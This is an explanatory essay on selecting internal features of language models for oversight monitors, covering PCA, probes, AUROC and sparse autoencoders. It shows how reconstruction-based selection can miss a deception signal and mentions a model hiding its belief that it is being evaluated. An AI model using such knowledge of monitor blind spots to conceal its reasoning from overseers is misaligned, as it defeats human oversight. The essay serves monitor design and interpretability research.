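# Choosing which internal features of an AI model to monitor by how well they reconstruct its activations

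## What a monitor reads and how reconstruction is measured

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of steps, and turns the result back into text. People overseeing the model can monitor the numbers as well as the text. The numbers are useful because they may encode information that never appears in the output, such as that the model is probably being tested. But there are a great many numbers and they have no labels, so overseers have to choose which ones, or which combinations of them, to monitor.

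One family of methods monitors the few quantities that allow the most accurate reconstruction of all a model's activations. Statisticians have compressed data in this way for more than a century. The approach particularly appeals to overseers because it needs no examples of the behaviour they fear. However, a high reconstruction score does not show that the selected quantities are the ones that matter for oversight.

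### Activations and directions

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and a stack of layers revises that vector, one layer after another. Most researchers picture the process in the way that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector acts as a running total, the "residual stream". A set of notes on that paper, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), gives the update for each kind of layer, and both kinds have the same form:

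new x = x + f(x)

Here x is the vector and f is what the layer computes. A layer can only add to the total, though what it adds may cancel something already there.

An activation is this vector at one layer and one token. A small model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation produces more than nine million numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens, and large models produce far more.

A monitor need not take those numbers one at a time. It can take a direction instead: a unit vector u, of the same length d as the activation. The projection of the activation onto it is a single number,

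u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d

and this number is large when the activation points strongly along u. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, follow exactly this quantity from token to token, to see how long a signal lingers in a model after it first appears.

Why should a direction mean anything? The usual answer is that models store features along directions, where a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state: the text is in French, the speaker is angry, the next word should be plural. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall the standard example from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands on "queen". If several features are present at once, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation is their sum:

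x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

with one direction w for each feature. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with good support, and they are candid that "feature" itself is hard to pin down. They offer three working definitions and do not fully commit to any of them.

### More features than dimensions

A model with 768 numbers per activation may represent more than 768 features, which is called superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so other features can interfere when a monitor reads one. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen by building tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions for five features kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from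 most inputs, the network stored extra features along directions that were no longer at right angles.

Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. When five directions are spread evenly around a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 of the strength of either neighbour. A network can tolerate this interference if the neighbours are seldom active and a nonlinear step filters out small readings. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, and any two of them interfere only slightly.

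*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sorts the outcomes in a similar toy model by comparing the number of features represented, r, with the width of the layer, m, and the total number of features, n. The features' directions can all be perpendicular when r is at most m, but they have to overlap when r is larger. When r is below n, the network leaves some features out, and no choice of directions to monitor in that layer could recover them. It is uncertain how closely large language models follow these toy models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They expect superposition to carry over but are much less sure about the precise geometry.

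### Probes and monitors

To find the direction that goes with a given property, researchers usually train a probe. They collect texts, label each one as having the property or not, run the texts through the model and fit a simple classifier to the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for requests for help with cyberattacks, using a layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe is linear and averages over the n tokens of a request:

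score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Training sets the weights w, which define a direction and a scale. The probe adds a constant to the weighted sum, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold.

A monitor is any detector that runs on a model's internal state or its text to flag behaviour. It can be a probe with a threshold or a second language model that reads the conversation. Kramár and colleagues combined the two, using a probe for the clear cases and passing the doubtful ones, 8 percent of requests, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

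The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms an overseer can tolerate, so researchers often compare detectors by a measure that needs no threshold. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

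Even with a good AUROC, a monitor still needs a threshold, and choosing one can go wrong. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an example from AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can hijack an AI agent. A threshold chosen from 100 harmless cases to hold the false alarm rate to 10 percent gave a rate of 18.7 percent on new harmless cases.

### Why a monitor has to choose

Saving computation is a weak reason to be selective about features for a single reading, because the model computes its activations anyway and a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that a probe that averages over a text takes roughly LH + 2H operations, where L is the number of tokens and H the length of the activation, while a text monitor with P parameters takes 2PL. With 1,000 tokens, activations of 5,000 numbers and a text monitor of a billion parameters,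 the probe takes about five million operations and the text monitor two trillion. This comparison holds only when the probe runs on the model that is doing the work. If an overseer has to replay the text through another model to get activations, the computation for that whole run must be included.

Capturing the activations also takes few resources. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured the delay from copying out one layer of a model with seven billion parameters. It could not detect a delay on single inputs, and measured one of 0.067 percent in batches of eight. The copy took up between 4 and 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. That is little for one conversation, but a service that kept every layer of every conversation would need that much for each layer, multiplied by the number of conversations.

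Compute is mainly a constraint on text monitors. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched or beat text monitors of around a billion parameters with orders of magnitude less computation, and that using probes as a first filter for stronger text monitors typically gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost. These savings are a good reason to read activations at all, but a much weaker reason to read only a few directions.

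The number of candidate features better explains why a monitor should read only some of them. Luo and colleagues worked with sets of 16,384 learned features for each of two small models, several times the number of dimensions in either. Suppose a monitor had an alarm on every feature in one of these sets, and each alarm went off wrongly on one harmless input in 10,000, which would be excellent by current standards. If the errors were independent, about four in five harmless inputs would still set off at least one alarm. Someone also has to work out what each feature represents before its alarm can mean anything to a person. Overseers' attention therefore limits how many features they can monitor long before computing power does.

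With labelled examples of each behaviour of interest, an overseer could easily choose what to monitor by training a probe for each behaviour and reading those directions. But labels do not exist for some of the behaviours that worry overseers most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that believes it is being evaluated and does not say so. Nobody can observe the belief, so nobody can confidently label examples of it. More generally, the paper notes that supervised methods can only learn from data where researchers already know what the activations contain. Even with plentiful labels, a probe may fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from its training data. Kramár and colleagues saw this when they applied probes trained on short requests to long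 ones.

A monitor may also need to catch behaviour that nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a model's features, partly because it would help to catch these "unknown unknowns". A probe cannot catch them, since its maker has to name the property first. A method that uses only the activations to find the directions that account for them might.

### Measuring reconstruction

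Write x for an activation and x̂ (read "x hat") for the attempt to rebuild it. The squared reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two, averaged over a large sample of activations:

error = E‖x − x̂‖²

The symbol E stands for the average, and ‖x − x̂‖² means: take the difference in each coordinate, square it, and add up the squares. On its own the number says little, because some layers have larger activations than others. So researchers divide by the error of the laziest possible method, which always answers with the mean activation μ, and subtract the result from one. This is the fraction of variance explained:

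FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than the mean, and a negative value means it is worse than the mean. The remainder, x − x̂, is the part that the reconstruction leaves out.

The last quantity is the read budget k, the number of features a monitor may read. Selection by reconstruction then has a precise statement. Out of all the candidate features, take the set S that solves

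minimise E‖x − x̂_S‖² subject to |S| ≤ k

where |S| is the number of features in the set and x̂_S is the best reconstruction from the readings in S alone. The behaviour that the overseer wants to catch appears nowhere in this formula.

Comparisons based on the number of features a monitor reads should specify whether it reads the same k features at every token or a different k each time from a larger set. Luo and colleagues use a set of 16,384 features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, about 20 per token here. Because the active features change between tokens, a person could not follow the readings by memorizing a list of 20. Their new autoencoder also carries information forward from earlier tokens, which gives it more nonzero entries to rebuild from. For a fair comparison, they also scored it with only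 20 entries per token, and its reconstruction stayed within the range of the ordinary SAEs.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest method that selects by reconstruction, and one can prove that it is the best at what it does. First subtract the mean, so that the activations centre on zero. Then start with a read budget of one. A monitor reads the projection u·x and rebuilds the activation as (u·x)u, the nearest point to x on the line through u. The remainder is at right angles to this line, so Pythagoras applies:

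‖x‖² = (u·x)² + ‖x − (u·x)u‖²

Averaging both sides gives the total variance on the left, which does not depend on u. On the right, the first term becomes the variance of the readings and the second becomes the reconstruction error. These two add up to a constant, so the direction with the smallest error is the one along which the activations vary most. *Two derivations of Principal Component Analysis on datasets of distributions* (2023) derives the same equivalence using matrices.

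For a budget of k, take k directions at right angles to one another, as the columns of a matrix V, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The same reasoning gives

error = tr(Σ) − tr(VᵀΣV)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FVE is then tr(VᵀΣV) / tr(Σ), which *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) calls the normalised explained variance. It remains to find the V that keeps the most.

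The covariance matrix has d special directions, its eigenvectors, which stand at right angles to one another and along which the readings are uncorrelated. These are the principal components. Put them in order of variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Any k-dimensional subspace contains each of them to some degree: wholly, partly or not at all. Let cᵢ be that degree, the squared length of the component's shadow in the subspace. Every cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to exactly k. The variance that the subspace keeps is

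c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + … + c_dλ_d

The weights total k and none can exceed 1, so the best choice is to give a weight of 1 to each of the k largest eigenvalues. The top k components therefore have the smallest squared error of any k-dimensional linear projection, and that error is λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019), a tutorial, derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

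In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a purely linear network, like PCA, kept only as many features as it had dimensions. Networks needed a nonlinear step to represent more features than that.

The proof also holds only for the activations that supplied Σ. If the model or its inputs change, the best subspace may change too. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give the exact loss from keeping the old subspace, which is the variance the new best subspace would keep minus the variance the old one still keeps. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* addresses the same problem with a variant of PCA that takes several datasets and picks the subspace whose worst result across them is as good as possible. This guards against a change in the data, but it still scores a subspace by variance alone.

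### An example with three coordinates

In a simple example, activations have only three coordinates, which are independent and have mean zero and variances 60, 39 and 1. The first two might track the topic and the style of the text. The third is +1 when the model deceives, which it does half the time, and −1 when it does not.

The read budget is two, so PCA keeps the first two coordinates. Their FVE is (60 + 39)/100 = 0.99, which is excellent by the usual standard. But they are independent of the third coordinate, so they have the same distribution whether or not the model is deceiving. No detector that reads only these two, linear or nonlinear, can do better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The third coordinate alone has an FVE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 1.

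An overseer who ignored reconstruction and picked two of the three coordinates at random would do better, including the third two times in three. "Equally often" is also the most favorable assumption, since a coordinate that takes only the values +1 and −1 has its greatest variance when the two are balanced. If the model deceived once in a thousand times, the variance of the third coordinate would be about 0.004.

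Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) describes an example from Chang (1983) in which simulated 15-dimensional data fall into groups. The first two principal components do not show the groups at all. Seeing them requires the first and last components.

An overseer could fix the method by weighting the squared error by each feature's importance, as Elhage and colleagues do in their toy models, but only if the overseer already knew which coordinate goes with deception. In this example, any weight above 39 on the third coordinate would bring it into the top two. An overseer who knew to put the weight there could read that coordinate directly instead.

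Variance and usefulness are different quantities, though they sometimes agree. A detector's accuracy doesn't measure the size of a signal or its share of the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a real speech model, wav2vec2. Probes on its activations identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but these figures don't show that the speaker takes up more of the activation. To find out, Shen and colleagues rebuild the activation from known properties, remove one property at a time and measure how much the error grows.

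### The reconstruction argument

The case for choosing features by reconstruction is seldom set out in full. Put as strongly as possible, it has four premises:

1. A feature set that rebuilds the activation keeps most of its information.
2. What it keeps includes what oversight needs.
3. That information sits in single features that a monitor can read and a person can name.
4. Those features bear on what the model does.

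If all four claims are true, the features that reconstruct activations well are the ones to monitor. Each claim could be false even if the others are true.

The first is the safest, but it still relies on a small assumption that variance measures information. In the example, the third coordinate accounts for 1 percent of the variance but is enough to answer a yes-or-no question completely.

The third premise can fail even when the reconstruction has kept everything an overseer needs. Reconstruction error determines only a subspace, and Gupte and colleagues point out that rotating the directions within it leaves the error unchanged. Suppose a monitor keeps the first and third coordinates of the example, and the first follows a bell curve. The third coordinate alone is a perfect detector. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each reading a mix of the two coordinates. A probe on both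 readings is still perfect, but either reading alone has an AUROC of only about 0.57. Gupte and colleagues saw something similar in a small language model after training it repeatedly on its own output. Further training of its sparse autoencoder largely restored the reconstruction. Probes that could use all the features also recovered, but probes restricted to the best few stayed worse than before.

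Fourth, a property may be easy to read in an activation without influencing the output. Shen and colleagues say that their method only observes and cannot show what role a property has in the model's computations. To establish that, someone has to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and there is some reason to believe it. A state that shapes a whole conversation, such as an intention to mislead, probably affects many later computations, so it would be surprising if it had no effect on the directions in which activations vary most. The three-coordinate example excludes this effect by assuming that the coordinates are independent. But a model can represent an important signal with small numbers, since a later layer can multiply a small coordinate by a large weight. The example therefore shows that the premise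 can fail, and no FVE below 1 can rule that out. How often it fails in practice depends on where real models keep the signals that overseers care about, which only evidence from those models can show.

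## Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions by reconstruction

Rotating the directions within a subspace does not change the reconstruction error, so the error alone cannot identify readings that a person can name. To distinguish between the rotations, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must rebuild each activation from only a few latents in a large dictionary. The method assumes that a model represents only a few of its many features at any one token, and that the directions that allow sparse reconstructions are therefore the directions of the features.

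### Why sparsity singles out directions

If two features are at right angles, an activation that contains only the first, with strength 3, has coordinates (3, 0). A dictionary made of the features' own directions reconstructs it with one latent of strength 3. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees uses two latents of strength 2.12 each. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the rotated dictionary has more active latents (2 against 1) and a larger sum of strengths (4.24 against 3), so a penalty on either quantity favours the features' own directions.

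Sparsity can also break the tie in favour of the wrong dictionary. If the two features nearly always occur together at equal strength, a typical activation is (3, 3). The rotated dictionary rebuilds this with a single latent of strength 4.24, while the features' own directions need two latents that sum to 6, so sparsity favours one latent for the combination. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's SAEs on its Gemma 3 models, describes a related open problem in which SAEs may merge independent features to improve sparsity, as they do in toy models.

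Sparsity matters even more when the dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, as superposition requires. An activation then has infinitely many exact reconstructions, all with zero error, so the error can't be used to choose among them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Developers first run the model over a large body of text and record its activation at one layer for every token. They train the SAE only on these recordings. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained their largest SAE on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of text that the model was pretrained on. For the chat versions, they continued training on the model's responses to users' prompts.

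The encoder turns an activation x, with d numbers, into a longer list z with m numbers, one for each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction along which one latent reads the activation, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then adds up one direction w for each latent, in proportion to its strength:

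x̂ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m

The directions w are the dictionary. A latent therefore has two directions, one for reading and one for rebuilding, and they need not be the same. In the original version of the method, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction accuracy. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants in small steps that lower the average loss, without using any labels.

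Developers usually fix the length of each w at 1. Otherwise training could halve every entry of z and double every w, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Computing one latent takes about d multiplications, the same as a linear probe, and computing all m latents takes m times as many. For the largest dense model in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the Qwen team at Alibaba, each activation has 5,120 numbers and each layer's SAE has about 80,000 latents, so the full encoder needs about 400 million multiplications per token at each layer. A monitor that follows only a few latents can skip most of that work if it can compute each one without the others.

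### Shrinkage and the alternatives to the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes latents read too low. Consider one latent on its own, with the right direction and a true strength of a. If it takes the value z, it contributes (a − z)² + λz to the loss, and the minimum is at

z = a − λ/2

With a = 3 and λ = 1, the latent reads 2.5. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the reconstruction worse without making it any sparser. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that scaling the readings back up afterwards may not be enough, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns.

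Their Gated SAE separates whether a latent is active from how strong it is:

g = W_gate(x − b) + c_gate

z = 1[g > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + c_mag)

Here 1[g > 0] is 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An on-off step gives training no gradient to follow, so the loss includes a third term, which is small when the gate values could rebuild the activation by themselves:

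loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂(ReLU(g))‖²

On models of up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs eliminated the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

In practice the gate and the magnitude use the same directions, so the encoder reduces to an ordinary one with a threshold θ for each latent. Its activation function is JumpReLU, which returns its input above θ and zero below it. The five overlapping directions described earlier show why a threshold helps. A neighbouring feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to a latent's reading, and ReLU lets this through as a false positive. Subtracting 0.35 from every reading before applying ReLU removes the false positive but cuts a true reading of 1 to 0.65. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.35 removes the false positive and leaves the true reading at 1.

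Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train such thresholds directly, with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The last symbol counts the nonzero entries of z, and its average over tokens is L0. For the single latent above, keeping a reading of strength a lowers the error by a² and adds λ to the penalty. The loss is therefore lowest when the reading is kept at full strength, with no shrinkage, if a² is greater than λ, and dropped otherwise. For almost every input, a tiny change in θ has no effect, so ordinary training cannot adjust it. Gradients are instead computed as if the jump were a steep ramp in a narrow window around θ, so that readings inside the window supply the training signal. The threshold then settles where keeping a borderline latent improves the reconstruction by λ on average.

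Gao and colleagues took a more direct route with their TopK version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the readings. Developers also set L0 directly by choosing k, whereas with the L1 version they have to try different values of λ until they get the L0 they want.

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, however complex the text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), explaining their choice of method in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, note that JumpReLU lets the number vary. TopK is also awkward for a monitor that reads only a few latents, because whether one latent is among the k largest depends on all the others. According to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), one public collection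 of TopK SAEs comes with a fixed threshold that gives the same average L0 and lets each latent be computed without the others.

### Dead latents and overactive ones

Many latents stop activating during training. A latent that doesn't activate contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient to revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90 percent of their latents died without countermeasures. They also report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary of 2024 were alive.

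They reduced the number of dead latents in two ways. Each latent starts training with the same direction for reading the activations and for rebuilding them, and an auxiliary loss trains some of the dead latents to rebuild what the reconstruction misses, which gives them a gradient again. Only 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. The definition of a dead latent is a practical one, so a latent for something that comes up once in 50 million tokens could count as dead even if it works as it should.

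Other latents activate too often to be much use as alarms. In *Jumping Ahead*, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary of 131,000. McDougall and colleagues eliminated them by penalizing latents that activate frequently.

### Labels come after training

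After training, a latent has a position in a list and two directions, but no name. To find out what it responds to, developers run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages where the latent is strongest and look for what they have in common. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this approach MaxAct in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Developers can also compare the latent's direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words that the direction makes most likely. For one latent in the survey, a passage that activates it strongly is about cooking starch, and the top words include "food", "consumer" and "products".

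People can't read passages for a million latents, so a language model usually does it. In the procedure *Qwen-Scope* describes, a stronger model receives the passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of the pattern they share.

Labels written this way are often too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" accounts for all its activations but also predicts many that never happen, yet an earlier automated scoring method rated that label highly. An overseer who trusted the label would expect an alarm at every "stop" and would mostly not get one. Such errors become more serious as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

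A better test has to detect false predictions as well as missed activations. McDougall and colleagues show a language model passages that activate the latent and passages that do not, then have it write a label. They give a model this label and a shuffled list of passages, and it has to identify the ones that activate the latent. Rarely active latents scored somewhat better than frequently active ones. The passages come from the same kind of text as the training data, so a good score does not guarantee that the label fits unusual inputs, where an accurate label matters most for monitoring.

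### Width, L0 and reconstruction error

A wider dictionary or a higher L0 generally gives a better reconstruction. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With m latents, k of them active, and natural logarithms,

1 − FVE = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For 32,768 latents with 32 active, the formula gives an error of 0.47. Quadrupling the number of latents would lower the error to 0.42, while quadrupling the number of active latents instead would lower it to 0.39. The second term does not involve m, so with 32 active latents the error given by the formula never falls below 0.20, however many latents there are. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the length of the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

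They also fitted the error against C, the computing used to train the SAE as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4:

1 − FVE = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

The exponent is so small that halving the part of the error that shrinks with compute takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. Extrapolating far beyond the data suggests that an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15. Adding a constant for the error floor improved the fit substantially, and the constant may reflect noise or some structure that sparse dictionaries cannot represent. But the two formulas give quite different values for the floor, so neither value is very reliable.

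More recent results are less regular. He et al. doubled L0 from 80 to 160 on a small Qwen3 model and saw little change in FVE. Wider dictionaries did not always help either. At one early layer, their SAEs with 65,000 latents reconstructed the attention outputs noticeably worse than those with 16,000.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which did much to popularise SAEs, studied a one-layer model. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had dictionaries with tens of millions of latents for their then-leading models. The open releases of 2025 and 2026 have narrower dictionaries but cover many more layers.

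| Release | Model | Latents per dictionary | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer research model | 512 to 131,072 | The only layer |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | One middle layer |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | One late layer |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16,000 to 1 million | All, with the widest at four layers |
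| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | All |
| He and colleagues | Three Qwen3 chat models | 16,000 to 65,000 | All in two models, some in the third |

The change is probably good for oversight. Nobody knows in advance which layer holds a given signal most clearly, and even the narrowest of these dictionaries has far more directions than any realistic read budget allows.

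### Choosing one SAE among many

Developers often train dozens of SAEs for the same layer and then have to choose between them. The standard tool is a trade-off curve. For a fixed width, they train SAEs of each design at several levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction quality against L0. They measure quality either by the FVE or by how little the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. One design is better than another by this standard if its curve is higher at every L0.

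In tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK beat the original ReLU version and roughly matched Gated SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU beat Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Researchers still use the curve to judge new designs. Yin and colleagues replaced the fixed activation function with a trainable one, and their main argument for it is that it lowers the error at the same L0.

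One assumption behind the curve is that fewer active latents make a description easier to understand. Gao and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 that could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with the lowest possible L0, but it would be only a lookup table. Comparing SAEs of equal width prevents this extreme case, but it does not show that either SAE contains latents worth reading.

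The curve also treats all variance as equally important, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading that can be. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lies along the first principal component. The cause is a few enormous values, often at the first token of a text, that can be mostly independent of the input. Let s be that component's share of the variance. An SAE that rebuilds the component almost perfectly leaves unexplained this fraction of everything else:

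(1 − FVE) / (1 − s)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 99.96 percent but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. A monitor that read only that first component would have an FVE of about 99.9 percent, and it might reveal almost nothing about the text. Most cases are less severe. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the unexplained fraction is about 2.1 times as large outside the first component as it is overall.

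Even two SAEs at the same point on the trade-off curve can have very different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from several random starting points and took the 50 latents in each whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. Only about 6 percent of these had a close match in another run. When they added a small L1 penalty, 95 percent did, while L0 and the error outside the first component changed by less than 1 percent. Their explanation is similar to the two-feature example. Several partly aligned latents can rebuild the dominant component as well as one aligned latent can, but their strengths have a larger sum, which the penalty discourages. This explanation may be incomplete, since many partly aligned latents remained under the penalty. Still, the L1 penalty that later designs dropped because of shrinkage evidently helped SAEs learn the same directions in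 different runs, and a trade-off curve would not have revealed the loss of this consistency.

A better curve also does not reliably bring better latents. In the Gated SAE study, raters who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from found the Gated SAE latents about as interpretable as the older kind, even though Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better. Delisle and Tan cite a similar result from SAEBench, a 2025 test suite, where a better trade-off did not reliably improve concept detection or automated interpretability scores. The curve is a reasonable way to reject a badly trained SAE, but a weak basis for choosing between two good ones.

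### Current practice

No single SAE design has become standard. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, while He and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues also changed the sparsity penalty so that it grows with the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which gives JumpReLU some of TopK's control over L0. They also use Matryoshka training, in which the first latents in the list must work on their own as a smaller dictionary. They finish training a few of their SAEs with a short round on the model's outputs.

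Developers have also begun to deal with the enormous activations. *Qwen-Scope* leaves them out of the training data. Delisle and Tan instead remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the rest of the activation by 34 percent at the same L0, but the improvement was between 1 and 5 percent in the other models they tested.

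*Gemma Scope 2* extends the method with crosscoders and transcoders. Crosscoders rebuild the activations of several layers from one set of latents, so they can represent a feature spread across those layers. Transcoders rebuild a layer's output from its input. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) instead drops the decoder and the reconstruction loss. In a small experiment on images of digits, a probe on the resulting features reached 93.4 percent accuracy, against 90.3 percent for a standard SAE. That is too little evidence to recommend the approach for language models, but it shows that useful features can come from training without reconstruction.

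McDougall and colleagues at Google say they are now less excited about research on new SAE architectures than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour in real models. They still list it as an open question whether SAEs can show that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing a hidden goal.

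## Picking a few features from an existing set

An overseer with a trained SAE and a read budget of 20 must choose 20 latents out of 16,000 or more. Choosing a new set for each input suits an auditor who wants to know what one activation contains, while a single fixed set suits alarms that run on all traffic. Either choice can be based on reconstruction, labels or gradients, and these criteria often select different latents.

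### Choosing afresh for each input

The simplest rule is to run the encoder and keep the k strongest latents. If the latents' directions are at right angles and their strengths are the projections onto those directions, no other k latents give a lower squared error, because dropping a latent of strength z adds exactly z² to the error.

When the directions overlap, the rule can give a poor reconstruction. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), with the labels "French", "legal text" and "Quebec court rulings". A French lease from Senegal gives the activation x = (2, 2), two units of French plus two of legal text. Its projections onto the three directions are 2, 2 and 2.8. If we break the tie for second place in favor of French, the two strongest latents add up to (4.24, 1.68), which accounts for only 36 percent of the squared length of x. The Quebec direction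 already contains a lot of French, so the sum counts French twice. A trained encoder can partly correct for this by using separate directions to read the activation.

Matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993, avoids the double counting by choosing one latent at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder r. At each step it finds the direction w with the largest projection w·r, adds that projection to the latent's strength, and subtracts what the latent now explains:

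new r = r − (w·r)w

By Pythagoras, the squared length of the remainder falls by (w·r)² at each step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) both build SAEs around this procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* notes that adding more latents is guaranteed not to increase the error, which is not true of other SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* states that, with more steps, the reconstruction approaches the projection of x onto the space that the dictionary spans. An SAE's dictionary usually spans the whole activation space, so with enough steps the method can reconstruct any vector, including pure noise.

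For the lease, matching pursuit first picks "Quebec court rulings" with a coefficient of 2.8. This explains 2.8² = 7.84 of the squared length of 8, or 98 percent, and leaves the remainder (−0.24, 0.32). The remainder's projections are −0.24 on "French", 0.32 on "legal text" and 0 on "Quebec court rulings", so the second pick is "legal text" at 0.32, which brings the total to about 99.3 percent. An auditor would see a strong reading for Quebec court rulings, a weak one for legal text and none for French, although the activation consists of equal parts French and legal text. Some versions of the algorithm allow negative coefficients. They pick "French" at −0.24 in the third step and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but they give a French document a negative coefficient for French.

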